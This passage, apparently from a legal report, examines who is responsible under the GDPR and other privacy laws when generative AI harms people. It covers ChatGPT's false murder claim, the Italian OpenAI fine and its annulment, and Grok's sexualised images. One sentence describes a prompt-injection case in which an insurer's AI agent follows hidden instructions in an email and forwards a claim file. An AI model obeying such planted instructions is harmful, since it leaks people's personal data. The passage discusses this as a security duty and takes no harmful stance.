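Retraining from scratch without the disputed data is the most thorough way to remove its influence, but also the most expensive. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) describes it as often computationally infeasible for large models. If a training run cost €50 million, an authority would be unlikely to order one for a single complaint. But developers train new models anyway, and leaving one person's data out of the next one adds very little expense. The man might have to wait months for that model. If the current model generated the false conviction from general patterns, its successor could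 also produce the same claim.

A reasonable response to his letter would probably be to add a filter within days, look for the cause, and test the next model before its release. The insurer can arrange the filter on its own website, but only the developer can look for the cause and test the next model.

### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

Two people have tried to get a correction from OpenAI with noyb's help. Both complaints concern ChatGPT, so the complainants could go directly to the company that can change the model.

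An Austrian complaint from April 2024 arose from a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records what happened next. In May 2024 the Austrian authority, the DSB, tried to get the parties to settle and said that if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI had its main European establishment. OpenAI answered the person's request for access to his data in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the DSB decided that the case was not for it alone. A complaint-handling unit at Ireland's DPC received it in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, its list of AI cases, still showed the complaint as pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it.

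The Norwegian case is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) adds that the gap between the ages it gave for the two boys was close to the real age difference between his sons. These details would make the story more believable to a neighbour. They also suggest that some of the answer came from information about him, although the murders did not.

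Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data and to have everyone who had received the output notified, and it suggested a fine.

Fine-tuning a model to give accurate answers about a man who has never been in the public eye would mean teaching it more about him, which he probably doesn't want. Training it to say that it doesn't know who he is would serve him better. The editing experiments suggest that even this could have side effects if OpenAI did it separately for each person who complained.

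By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that searched the web, and noyb acknowledged that this might make the story less likely to return. heise online reported that ChatGPT no longer repeated it. Web search seems to have fixed the answer, but no one had shown that the underlying model had changed. The old conversation was still available through its link.

noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company because, in its view, the people there make the decisions about the model, and the Irish office mainly handles sales. It also argued that even if the Irish company were a joint controller, Holmen could choose to complain about only one of them. The Irish DPC became the lead authority all the same. noyb listed the case as pending in late November 2026, with no new entry since 30 June 2025.

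The companies and authorities spent much of the time on which OpenAI company and which national authority should handle each complaint. Neither complaint depended on whether OpenAI was a controller or a processor. Someone accused in the output of an insurer's assistant may have to find out who made the model and then face the same dispute.

### Warnings to users and the ChatGPT taskforce

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's output "may not always be accurate". In 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate national investigations into ChatGPT. In preliminary views published in May 2024, the taskforce said such warnings help users avoid misunderstanding an answer but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

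The taskforce also objected to making users responsible for compliance. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's principle that "controllers should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects". A company that offers a chatbot to the public should assume that people will eventually type in personal data, and it can't defend itself by pointing to a rule against doing so. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* reads this as essentially ruling out a term that makes users responsible for what they enter.

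The insurer is in the same position. A customer who has just had a collision will obviously mention the other driver, so a notice telling her not to enter names would be a weak defence. A notice telling her to check the answers would be an even weaker defence where the man is concerned, since he never saw it and never used the assistant.

The taskforce's principle protects data subjects, so it doesn't stop a developer from passing the risk to another company, such as the insurer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms, which make the customer responsible for checking answers, are therefore compatible with the principle as long as the customer doesn't pass that burden on to individuals. A small deployer thus takes on responsibility from a large supplier and can't pass it to anyone else.

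The taskforce observed that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when ChatGPT's technical complexity made rectification unfeasible. Erasure might satisfy the accused man, who would be happy if the assistant said nothing about him. It would be less suitable for a doctor whose speciality the model got wrong, since she presumably wants patients to find her. The taskforce left the point largely open, and William Fry stresses that its report is not formal guidance.

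### Who pays the €10,000

Suppose the accusation spreads, the man loses a job offer, and a court values his loss at €10,000. Article 82 of the GDPR gives him a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement. He would have to show more than a false answer, because a controller that took every reasonable step may not have infringed the accuracy principle. His claim would be easier to prove against an insurer that never tested its assistant or ignored his first letter.

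If the insurer and the developer are joint controllers and both bear some responsibility for the damage, each is liable to the man for the full €10,000. He can sue only the insurer, which has an office in his town, and leave it to seek the developer's share. The reason, given in Recital 146 as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, is that people should receive "full and effective compensation". If a court later found the developer 70 per cent responsible, the insurer could recover €7,000 from it. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the insurer, not the man, would bear that loss.

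If the developer is a processor, it is liable only if it has broken a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or has acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. A developer that ran its model normally has done neither. The man still gets €10,000 from the insurer, but the insurer can't use Article 82 to recover any of it from the developer. If the insurer had told the developer to block the man's name, and the developer had agreed but forgotten, the developer would have acted against an instruction. If a second customer then received the same accusation, the developer could be liable for the damage from the repetition.

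If the insurer and the developer are separate controllers, the man may have more to prove. Full liability applies to companies involved in "the same processing". The insurer might be responsible only for the answer and the developer only for training, in which case he would have to link each company's infringement to his loss. A court could instead treat the training and the answer as parts of the same processing. Either company escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

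Contracts affect who ends up paying. The insurer never signed the developer's standard terms, so the cap in those terms wouldn't obviously limit its €7,000 claim under Article 82. But if the insurer claimed the money from the software company under their contract, the software company might recover only €5,000 from the developer because of the cap in the earlier example. It would then lose €2,000 on an error it didn't make.

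The amounts also affect which repair is worth making. Fifty claims like this one would cost the developer €350,000, which is more than enough to justify a filter and some better testing but far less than the cost of retraining a large model.

### Five faults compared

The accusation is only one way a model can harm somebody. In the table below, "match" means that the company likely to be the controller can also fix the cause of the fault.

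| Fault | Who can fix it | Who is probably the controller | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reveals a telephone number from its training data | Developer, in the model or with a filter for all customers; deployer, with a filter on its own product | Developer for training; deployer for its use of the model, perhaps jointly with the developer | Mostly, because the developer is at least responsible for the training data |
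| The model makes a false statement about someone | Developer, if the model invented it; deployer, if it came from the deployer's documents | Deployer, perhaps jointly with the developer | Yes for the deployer's documents; for an invented claim, only if the developer is a controller too |
| The model contributes to a biased decision | Deployer, by changing the criteria, reviewing decisions or stopping; developer, by reducing bias in the model | Deployer; also the seller of a ready-made score | Often, but not if the bias comes from the underlying model |
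| An agent leaks data through a connected tool | Deployer and application builder, by limiting access; developer, by making the model harder to trick | Deployer, with the others often its processors | Mostly, because processors have security duties of their own |
| A model makes a sexualised image of a real person | Developer or service provider, with filters or by withdrawing the feature; for a downloaded model, whoever runs the copy | A provider offering the service to the public; otherwise the person or company that makes or publishes the image | Often for a hosted service; poorly for a downloaded model |

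A deployer can deal with bias more easily than with an invented criminal conviction. An employer whose model marks down applicants with foreign names can remove the names before sending the CVs to the model, compare the results for different groups, and have a person review the rejections. It also decides how to use the model's score. These powers fit the role of controller, though less well if the model infers an applicant's origin from a school or a turn of phrase, because the employer can't delete everything that might reveal it.

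How a regulator classifies the companies matters least for leaks through tools. For example, a stranger could email the insurer hidden instructions to forward a claim file, and the insurer's AI agent could follow them. The insurer could have denied the agent access to old files, the software company could have required approval before the agent sent any message, and the developer could have trained the model to ignore such instructions. Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take appropriate security measures, so the software company and the developer can't simply say that security was the insurer's job.

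For open-weight models, the gap is widest with sexualised images. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse requests for nude pictures of real people, and can switch the feature off if its filters fail. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. The person who makes the image may fall outside the GDPR while it stays on a private computer. They become easier to reach under the law only after they publish it, when much of the damage has already happened.

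The law can still apply to the developer at an earlier stage. In one of the EDPB's examples, an organisation collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, but does nothing to protect the recordings or limit malicious uses of the tool. The EDPB says the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interests, which is usually the only realistic legal basis for training on scraped data. If authorities took the same view of photographs, a developer would have to address the risk of sexualised images before training its model on pictures of real people, while it could still choose the pictures and build in safeguards.

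## What regulators and courts have ordered AI companies to do

In generative AI cases, European authorities have mostly pursued companies that offer a chatbot or image generator to the public under their own name. These companies run the service, write the privacy notice and have often trained the model too, so their role as controller is seldom disputed. The cases are therefore better evidence of what an authority can make a controller change than of who the controller is when several firms share the work.

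### Italy's restriction on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. The Italian supervisory authority, the Garante, began investigating after reading about the bug in the press, and soon widened its inquiry. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), usually called Decision 755, the Garante was also worried that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, gave out false information about people, and did nothing to keep young children off the service.

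On 30 March the Garante temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. Twelve days later it agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI made nine changes, most of them by the end of April.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain the training to users and to people who had never used ChatGPT | Published a notice and linked to it before sign-up |
| Let both groups object to the use of their data for training | Provided online forms |
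| Let people correct false output about them, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible | Accepted requests by form and email, but was still researching correction |
| Stop relying on a contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Chose legitimate interests |
| Ask users' ages, then introduce proper age verification | Asked for a date of birth, then hired an outside company, Yoti |
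| Run an information campaign, with content agreed in advance | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing the content |

Most of this concerned the website around the model, so OpenAI could do it within weeks. Correction was harder because it involved the model itself. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where possible, such as by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of the answers altogether. It had also trained its models to refuse requests for private information about anyone who wasn't a public figure. OpenAI sounded less hopeful in the reply that led to noyb's Austrian complaint a few months later, where it said it could only block certain prompts.

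The Garante treated OpenAI as the controller for its users' data and for the training, which used data about people who may never have heard of ChatGPT. Yoti, a processor, estimated a user's age from a selfie or checked an identity document or credit card, and gave OpenAI only the result and a session number. Age checks are easy to hand to a processor because they don't depend on how the model works.

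### Decision 755 and the €15 million fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the data breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training, had given people inadequate information, had no system for checking ages, and had not carried out the 2023 campaign as ordered. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

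The dispute over the legal basis was partly about when OpenAI had to choose one. The Garante argued that a controller must choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data, and that OpenAI had trained the model well before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The earliest assessment OpenAI could produce was a draft from 24 February 2023. A second document, which weighed OpenAI's interests against those of the people affected, was undated. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, without expecting it to become a major consumer service, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU began using it as a consumer service.

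Changing the model could not have cured OpenAI's failure to write an assessment before training it, though OpenAI could write a better one for its next model. Nor could it have cured the late notification. The two main penalties, a payment and an advertising campaign, were easy for OpenAI to carry out and would not have changed ChatGPT's answers.

False output was one of the Garante's concerns in March 2023, but the authority did not fine OpenAI for it. So even if the fine had stood, the man whom the insurer's assistant accused of fraud could not have used it as a precedent on accuracy.

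### The Court of Rome's annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", when a company processes data in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case and works with the others. A company with no establishment in the EU can't use this system and may have to deal with every national authority separately. OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024.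 The Italian Garante had already opened its proceedings by then, but didn't reach a decision for more than eight months.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by February 2024. It had sent Ireland the files on those it considered continuing. The court rejected this distinction, relying largely on a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that acquire a main establishment in the middle of a case. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The EDPB had written that the problem arose "mainly" with continuing breaches, which the court took to imply that it could also arise with finished ones.

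The court also saw a practical problem with making competence depend on whether a breach was over, because a judge would then have to examine the breach before deciding whether the authority was entitled to examine it. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin. The court found that the exceptions for urgent measures and for cases that affect people in only one country did not apply.

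The court left the other nine grounds undecided, so the judgment does not establish whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or told people enough about it. The judgment also does not settle any question about roles, because OpenAI did not use any of the ten grounds to dispute that it was the controller.

Lawyers disagree about whether the DPC can take up the alleged breaches. ADVANT Nctm expects it to, since the case file "merely changes hands" (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because a lead authority's powers come from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment there when it launched ChatGPT (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026). If they are right, the judgment ended the Garante's role and left no other regulator able to pursue the alleged breaches.

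Christakis and Monga's objection is particularly strong for the data breach, which OpenAI reported to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, the day before its Irish subsidiary came into existence. They also worry that other companies could use the same route. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before the first fine, those authorities could lose all their pending cases.

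This gap affects penalties more than remedies. If ChatGPT generates a false claim today that someone has a criminal conviction, the DPC is the lead authority and can order OpenAI to act, regardless of its powers over events in 2023. The person is more likely to face delay, as happened with noyb's complaints.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. In November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) showed no appeal, though the Garante may have filed one without announcing it.

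PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities have announced since 2018. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine over advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

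The 2023 restriction achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with OpenAI's privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks, which the company introduced under threat of losing the Italian market. The court annulled only Decision 755, long after those changes had taken effect.

### Replika and the claim of a single fine

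The Cross-Border Data Forum article subtitled "One Fine, Zero Survivors" describes Decision 755 as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI's launch period. The claim would be wrong without the limit to that period, because the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025. The Garante has also fined Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, €158,000 over its handling of data and protection of minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

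Replika lets people create a virtual friend, partner or mentor. The Garante restricted it in February 2023, partly because it gave children unsuitable replies. In its 2025 decision, the Garante found that at the time of the restriction Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages, although the company said it excluded minors. The Garante fined Luka and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR.

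The Garante treated Luka as the controller for the service it offered. Luka could fix all three faults itself, because a company that sells an app can write a notice and check its users' ages even if another company trained the model. The decision therefore supports holding an application company responsible for its product, but it doesn't establish that the company is responsible for every harmful reply the model gives. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had developed and trained the model.

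The software company behind the insurer's assistant built it for a business customer, the insurer, which decided what the assistant was for. Luka had no such customer between itself and its users. The software company's position would be much like Luka's if it sold a claims chatbot directly to drivers.

Authorities also warn smaller companies that build applications. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* mentions a warning to an Italian start-up whose plug-in for Slack and Teams analyses employees' chats to estimate their stress. Employees would choose whether to use it. The start-up can redesign or withdraw the plug-in, whereas Slack and Microsoft only supply the chat software.

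### DeepSeek, Clothoff and a warning to users

At the start of 2025, the Garante restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek's chatbot. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) groups authorities' concerns about the service into several themes, including unclear privacy policies, transfers of data to China, training without a clear legal basis and weak protection for children. The Italian restriction was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article.

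The two companies can stop serving Italian users, so in that sense the order was addressed to the right parties. But DeepSeek has also published the weights of its main models, and the restriction doesn't apply to a company in Milan that runs its own copy.

In October 2025 the Garante provisionally restricted data processing by the British Virgin Islands company behind Clothoff, an app that alters photographs to make clothed people appear naked. This was the app's purpose, so the company could hardly blame its customers for misusing it.

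In December, after receiving reports about services that imitate people's faces and voices, the Garante formally warned users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making and sharing these imitations without consent could seriously violate people's rights. It did not address the warning to the providers, but reminded them that they must design their services to comply with data-protection law.

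Only the provider can refuse requests for fake nudes from every user, since each user controls only their own requests. However, the provider of a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT can argue more plausibly than Clothoff's provider that the user chose the purpose, because a request for a fake nude is one among the millions it receives.

### Grok's training data, images and false statements

Grok is xAI's chatbot, built into the social network X. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to prohibit X from using its users' public posts to train Grok. William Fry's *Firm but Fair* notes that the DPC had never before used this power, which comes from section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. X promised the court that it would suspend processing of the data, and later made the promise permanent.

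X and xAI were separate companies at the time, so the DPC had acted against X, which held the posts, instead of xAI, which was developing the model. X could fully comply with a demand to stop using the posts for training, but it could not have retrained a model that had already learned from them. xAI would have had to do that. Acting against the company that holds the data works well if the authority does so before the model is trained on it.

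Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* reports that the DPC opened new inquiries into X's Irish company in 2025. One, announced that April, concerns the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. In February the ICO opened formal investigations into X's Irish company and xAI. The same month, the DPC opened an inquiry into X's Irish company, covering the creation of the images and their publication on X.

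The two authorities thus started with different parts of the same service. xAI can retrain the model to refuse these requests, while X controls the button that users press and can remove the image feature from its platform and delete what users have posted. The ICO chose to investigate both companies, which makes each less likely to refer the authority to the other. It must therefore also consider what each company decided, since common ownership alone does not make two firms joint controllers.

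On 23 February 2026, data-protection authorities from many countries issued a joint statement on AI-generated imagery. They told organisations that develop or use such systems to build in safeguards against misuse, be open about what the systems can do, give people an effective way to have images removed, and add protections for children. The statement is not an order, and it doesn't divide these tasks between developers and deployers. A photo-editing company that relies on another firm's model could set up a removal form itself but might have to ask its supplier for the safeguards.

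A company may also refuse to make a change that it is able to make. Securiti's *Global AI Regulations Roundup* (2026) describes a June 2026 privacy ruling that the companies responsible for Grok had not obtained valid consent to use people's information in sexualised deepfakes. The companies rejected a recommendation to suspend the tool but agreed to reduce the risks, submit quarterly progress reports and undergo independent audits. Suspension would have been the quickest and technically easiest of these measures, so the obstacle was commercial.

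A German order against xAI comes closer to what the accused man wants, although it is not a data-protection ruling. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court granted Campact, a campaigning association, a preliminary injunction that prohibited xAI from repeating a claim by Grok's account on X that Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it had appeared on the account of xAI's chatbot, and applied the German law that protects people and organisations against false statements of fact.

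The court asked whose statement the chatbot's output was, and ordered xAI, which ran the chatbot, to stop making the statement. xAI could comply by filtering its own service, regardless of what remained in the model's weights. The court did not need to ask who determined the purposes and means of processing. Campact could not have relied on the GDPR, because it is an association and not a living person.

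However, this reasoning may not help the accused man against a developer. Grok posted publicly under its own name, but the insurer's assistant appears on the insurer's website and probably uses the insurer's logo. A court might well attribute the assistant's statement to the insurer, in which case the order would apply only to the insurer and not to the developer.

### Changes that the Irish authority obtained without a decision

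Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) work on AI never reaches a court. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes a voluntary system in which companies show the DPC a product before they start using personal data for it. The DPC can then influence the design while it is still easy to change. This system is separate from the DPC's formal inquiries and complaint handling.

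Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with controllers, and 79 per cent of that contact concerns generative AI, according to a talk by its deputy commissioner that Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

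The usual result was a set of recommendations. The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) says it obtained significant improvements in companies' legal bases, their explanations to users, the amount of data they used and their protection of children. Transparency was the most persistent problem and came up in 72 per cent of the outcomes (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies said little for reasons they thought were good, such as not wanting criminals to learn how a fraud-detection system worked. The DPC told them that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for not explaining it beforehand.

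The best-documented example is Meta's plan to train its language models on Facebook and Instagram posts, which it paused in June 2024 after discussions with the DPC. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, when Meta began training in May 2025, it had clearer notices, a better way for people to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. Meta held the posts, trained the model and ran the service, so it could make all these changes without asking another company.

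It also helped that people could object before Meta trained the model. Anyone who objected before May 2025 could have their posts left out of the training data. After training, they would have had to rely on filters or on unlearning, which still works unevenly. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s December 2026 agreement with several companies, under which they will not train models on private messages, has the same advantage. The DPC says it will check that the companies comply and take further action if necessary.

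Outsiders learn little about the law from these discussions, because a recommendation to one company doesn't bind another and no judge reviews the reasoning. The authority that conducted the discussions is also the source of the claim that they brought significant improvements, although Meta's changes and X's undertaking are on the public record. The Cross-Border Data Forum article makes a fair distinction between improving particular products and establishing what the rules are. Europe has seen a good deal of product improvement but very little clarification of the rules.

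Voluntary supervision also favours companies that an authority already knows. Google has a European headquarters in Dublin and staff whose job is to talk to the DPC. A small software firm that builds an assistant on another company's API probably has neither, and may launch its product without any authority hearing of it.

### The links that authorities have pursued

Regulators and courts have paid most attention to developers that run their own public services, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. These developers are easy to identify, attract complaints from all over Europe, and can change both the service and the model. Application companies come next. Luka is the clearest case, but the faults the Garante found were in its app, not in the underlying model.

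Regulators and courts have mostly not acted against data suppliers. X is an exception, and it was supplying its own users' posts. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99 per cent of the data for its initial training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also said that neither Common Crawl nor the companies that licensed data to OpenAI helped to prepare the training data. The Garante fined only OpenAI. This put the duty on the company that could filter the data before training, and it fits the EDPB's later view that a company reusing a scraped dataset is a controller in its own right.

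None of these authorities had to decide whether a developer whose model answers requests from other companies' products is a processor or a joint controller. The Austrian decision on Microsoft 365 Education comes nearest, but it did not concern a model's output. Cloud companies that resell models, websites that host open weights, and developers whose weights other people have downloaded have not faced a comparable order.

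Ordinary deployers are also missing from these cases. Suppose an authority went beyond the insurer and ordered the developer to stop the model from accusing the other driver. If the developer replied that it was only a processor acting on the insurer's instructions, the authority would have to decide whether that was true, a question that the ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek cases never raised.

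## Privacy laws outside Europe

Judges in California, applying a wiretapping law, have considered whether a company that supplies AI for another firm's call centre is only that firm's tool. The state's general privacy law takes a different approach, as do the laws of South Korea, Canada and Australia.

### California's businesses, service providers and third parties

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives most duties to a *business*, a for-profit company above a certain size that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use people's personal information. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), government bodies and many non-profits do not count as businesses, so a city council could run a chatbot without taking on these duties.

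A *service provider* handles personal information for a business under a written contract that restricts what the provider may do with it. Most other recipients are *third parties*. A business sells personal information if it gives it to a third party in return for money or something else of value, and it must stop selling a person's information within 15 business days if that person objects.

California's categories resemble controller and processor, but the contract matters more than it does in Europe. Under the GDPR, a firm that only follows its customer's instructions is a processor even if the two never signed the required contract. California makes the written contract part of the definition of a service provider. De Almeida Afonso, writing for the compliance company Secure Privacy, warns that a recipient without a compliant contract is not a service provider, and that giving it the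 data may count as a sale.

The two systems differ most on whether a supplier can learn from its customers' data. Under the California rule reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7050(a)(3)*, a service provider may use a business's data internally to "build or improve the quality of the services" it provides to that business, even if their contract doesn't mention this. It may not use the data to perform services for anyone else. For example, the regulations let an email marketing firm study how a client's customers respond to its emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but the firm may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another company.

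This would mean that if a model invented criminal convictions in forty companies' assistants, its developer could study all forty conversations and correct the general fault while remaining a service provider. The ICO, by contrast, treats a developer that uses such data to improve its own model as a separate controller. De Almeida Afonso's list of permitted uses also includes preventing and investigating security incidents and fraud, so California expressly permits some of the abuse monitoring that is hard to reconcile with a processor's role in Europe.

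It is less clear how far a developer may go in training on the conversations. If the model memorised a driver's name and address from one insurer's conversation and repeated them to a rival insurer's customer, the developer would arguably have used the data to serve someone else. A developer can't separate personal data from general lessons inside a model's weights as neatly as the email firm can keep its mailing lists apart from what it learns about writing emails.

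The regulations permit but don't require a service provider to improve its model. Its contract must hold it to the same level of privacy protection that the act requires of a business, and may require it to help with people's requests, according to Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors*. Under a provision reproduced by ANA (2024), the American advertisers' association, a business that never enforces its contract or tests the provider's systems might lose the defence that it had no reason to suspect a violation.

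People can ask a business to correct inaccurate information about them. The regulations let the business argue that a correction would take "disproportionate effort", and its size and technical limitations support this argument. But a business that has not set up adequate processes for handling requests can't make it. The effect on the person may also outweigh the burden on the business if a refusal would probably deny them a service or an opportunity.

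This is similar to the stricter reading of a controller's "capabilities" in Europe, under which a company can't rely on limits that it created itself. However, the California condition concerns how a company handles requests, not how it designs the model. A developer could handle requests efficiently and still argue that it can't correct the weights.

### Ambriz v. Google and the capability test

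Misael Ambriz sued Google after calling the customer service line of Verizon, an American telephone company. Verizon used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which answers callers through a virtual agent. According to Inside Class Actions (2024), if the software passes a caller to an employee, it allegedly continues to record and analyse the conversation to help the employee in real time.

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits outsiders from intercepting a communication without the consent of everyone taking part. Verizon was a party to its own calls, so it could hardly be an outsider. Ambriz's case depended on whether Google was an outsider to those calls. MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* reported that Google described its software as "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". People would not normally accuse a tape recorder's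 manufacturer of eavesdropping when a company uses the machine to record a call.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim in June 2024 because the act exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google was acting as Verizon's agent. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint, which also covered calls to companies such as Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, and Lin allowed it to proceed on 10 February 2025.

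American judges have used two tests for software suppliers in these cases:

- Under the *extension test*, the supplier is an extension of its customer unless it actually uses the conversations for its own purposes.
- Under the *capability test*, the supplier is an outsider if it could use them for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

Judge Lin chose the capability test, following the reasoning of the earlier decision in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The plaintiffs had alleged that Google was able to use the calls to improve its AI models, and Top Class Actions (2025) reports that this allegation was enough. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so she did not find that Google had trained on anyone's call or broken the law.

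A second judge in the same district, Susan Illston, adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* in August 2025. A woman who had phoned in a pizza order alleged that her call, including her name, address and card details, went through the servers of an AI company that supplied Domino's. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) notes that this decision, too, only refused to dismiss the claim. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another, so a supplier might still face the extension test before a different judge.

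The extension test is close to the European approach, under which a processor does not become a controller merely because it could misuse the data. The capability test can put a supplier at legal risk before it has used the data for its own purposes.

The rule concerns a supplier's ability to exploit a conversation. The safest response for a supplier may be to give up that ability, for instance by deleting each conversation immediately or encrypting it with a key that only the customer holds. Callers would have more privacy, but if the virtual agent later told someone something false, the supplier would have no record from which to find the cause.

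California's privacy regulations let a service provider learn from its customers' conversations, but a provider that retains this option gives plaintiffs evidence of its capability under the state's wiretapping law. Asking callers for consent would solve much of the problem, and the company that answers the phone can ask more easily than its service provider.

None of this would help the man whom the insurer's assistant accused of fraud. He took no part in the conversation, so nobody intercepted his communications. The customer who typed his name might have a claim against the developer, even if the false answer didn't harm her.

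### South Korea's three ways of obtaining a model

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission issued guidelines on generative AI on 6 August 2025. They divide a project into four phases, which the law firm Shin & Kim lists as setting an objective, choosing a strategy, training and development, and deployment and management. The strategy depends on how an organisation gets its model, and the guidelines distinguish three ways:

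| How the organisation gets its model | What it can change | What the guidelines emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a commercial model through an API | Its contract, settings and use of the model | Licences that exclude data retention and retraining |
| Downloads an off-the-shelf model, perhaps to fine-tune it | Its own copy, including the weights | Checking where the model came from |
| Develops its own | The training data and everything after it | Safeguards through all four phases |

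A company that calls a model through an API can't clean the training data, so the guidelines direct it to its contract with the provider. This is a more practical starting point than asking who determined the purposes and means of processing. Baker McKenzie reports that the Commission recommends business versions that switch off retention and training by default when an organisation handles sensitive data. Even a small customer can choose such a version if a provider offers one.

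Asia Business Daily, in *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*, expected the guidelines to be most useful to companies that use commercial models or fine-tune open ones. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's first privacy guidelines for gen AI*, reports that they also address companies that develop models. In the insurer's case, the software company would follow the advice for API customers, and the developer would follow the advice for companies that build their own models.

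The guidelines are weaker on what happens after something goes wrong. Under them, organisations should offer people feasible ways to exercise their rights and explain any technical limits. But the insurer could reply that it can't change the model, and the developer that a correction isn't feasible. Both might have followed the guidelines, and the accused man would still need a regulator to decide which of them must add a filter.

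### Canada's rule of control

Canada's federal privacy law for companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), does not define controllers or processors, according to DataGuidance. It makes an organisation responsible for personal information under its control, including information it has sent to another company for processing.

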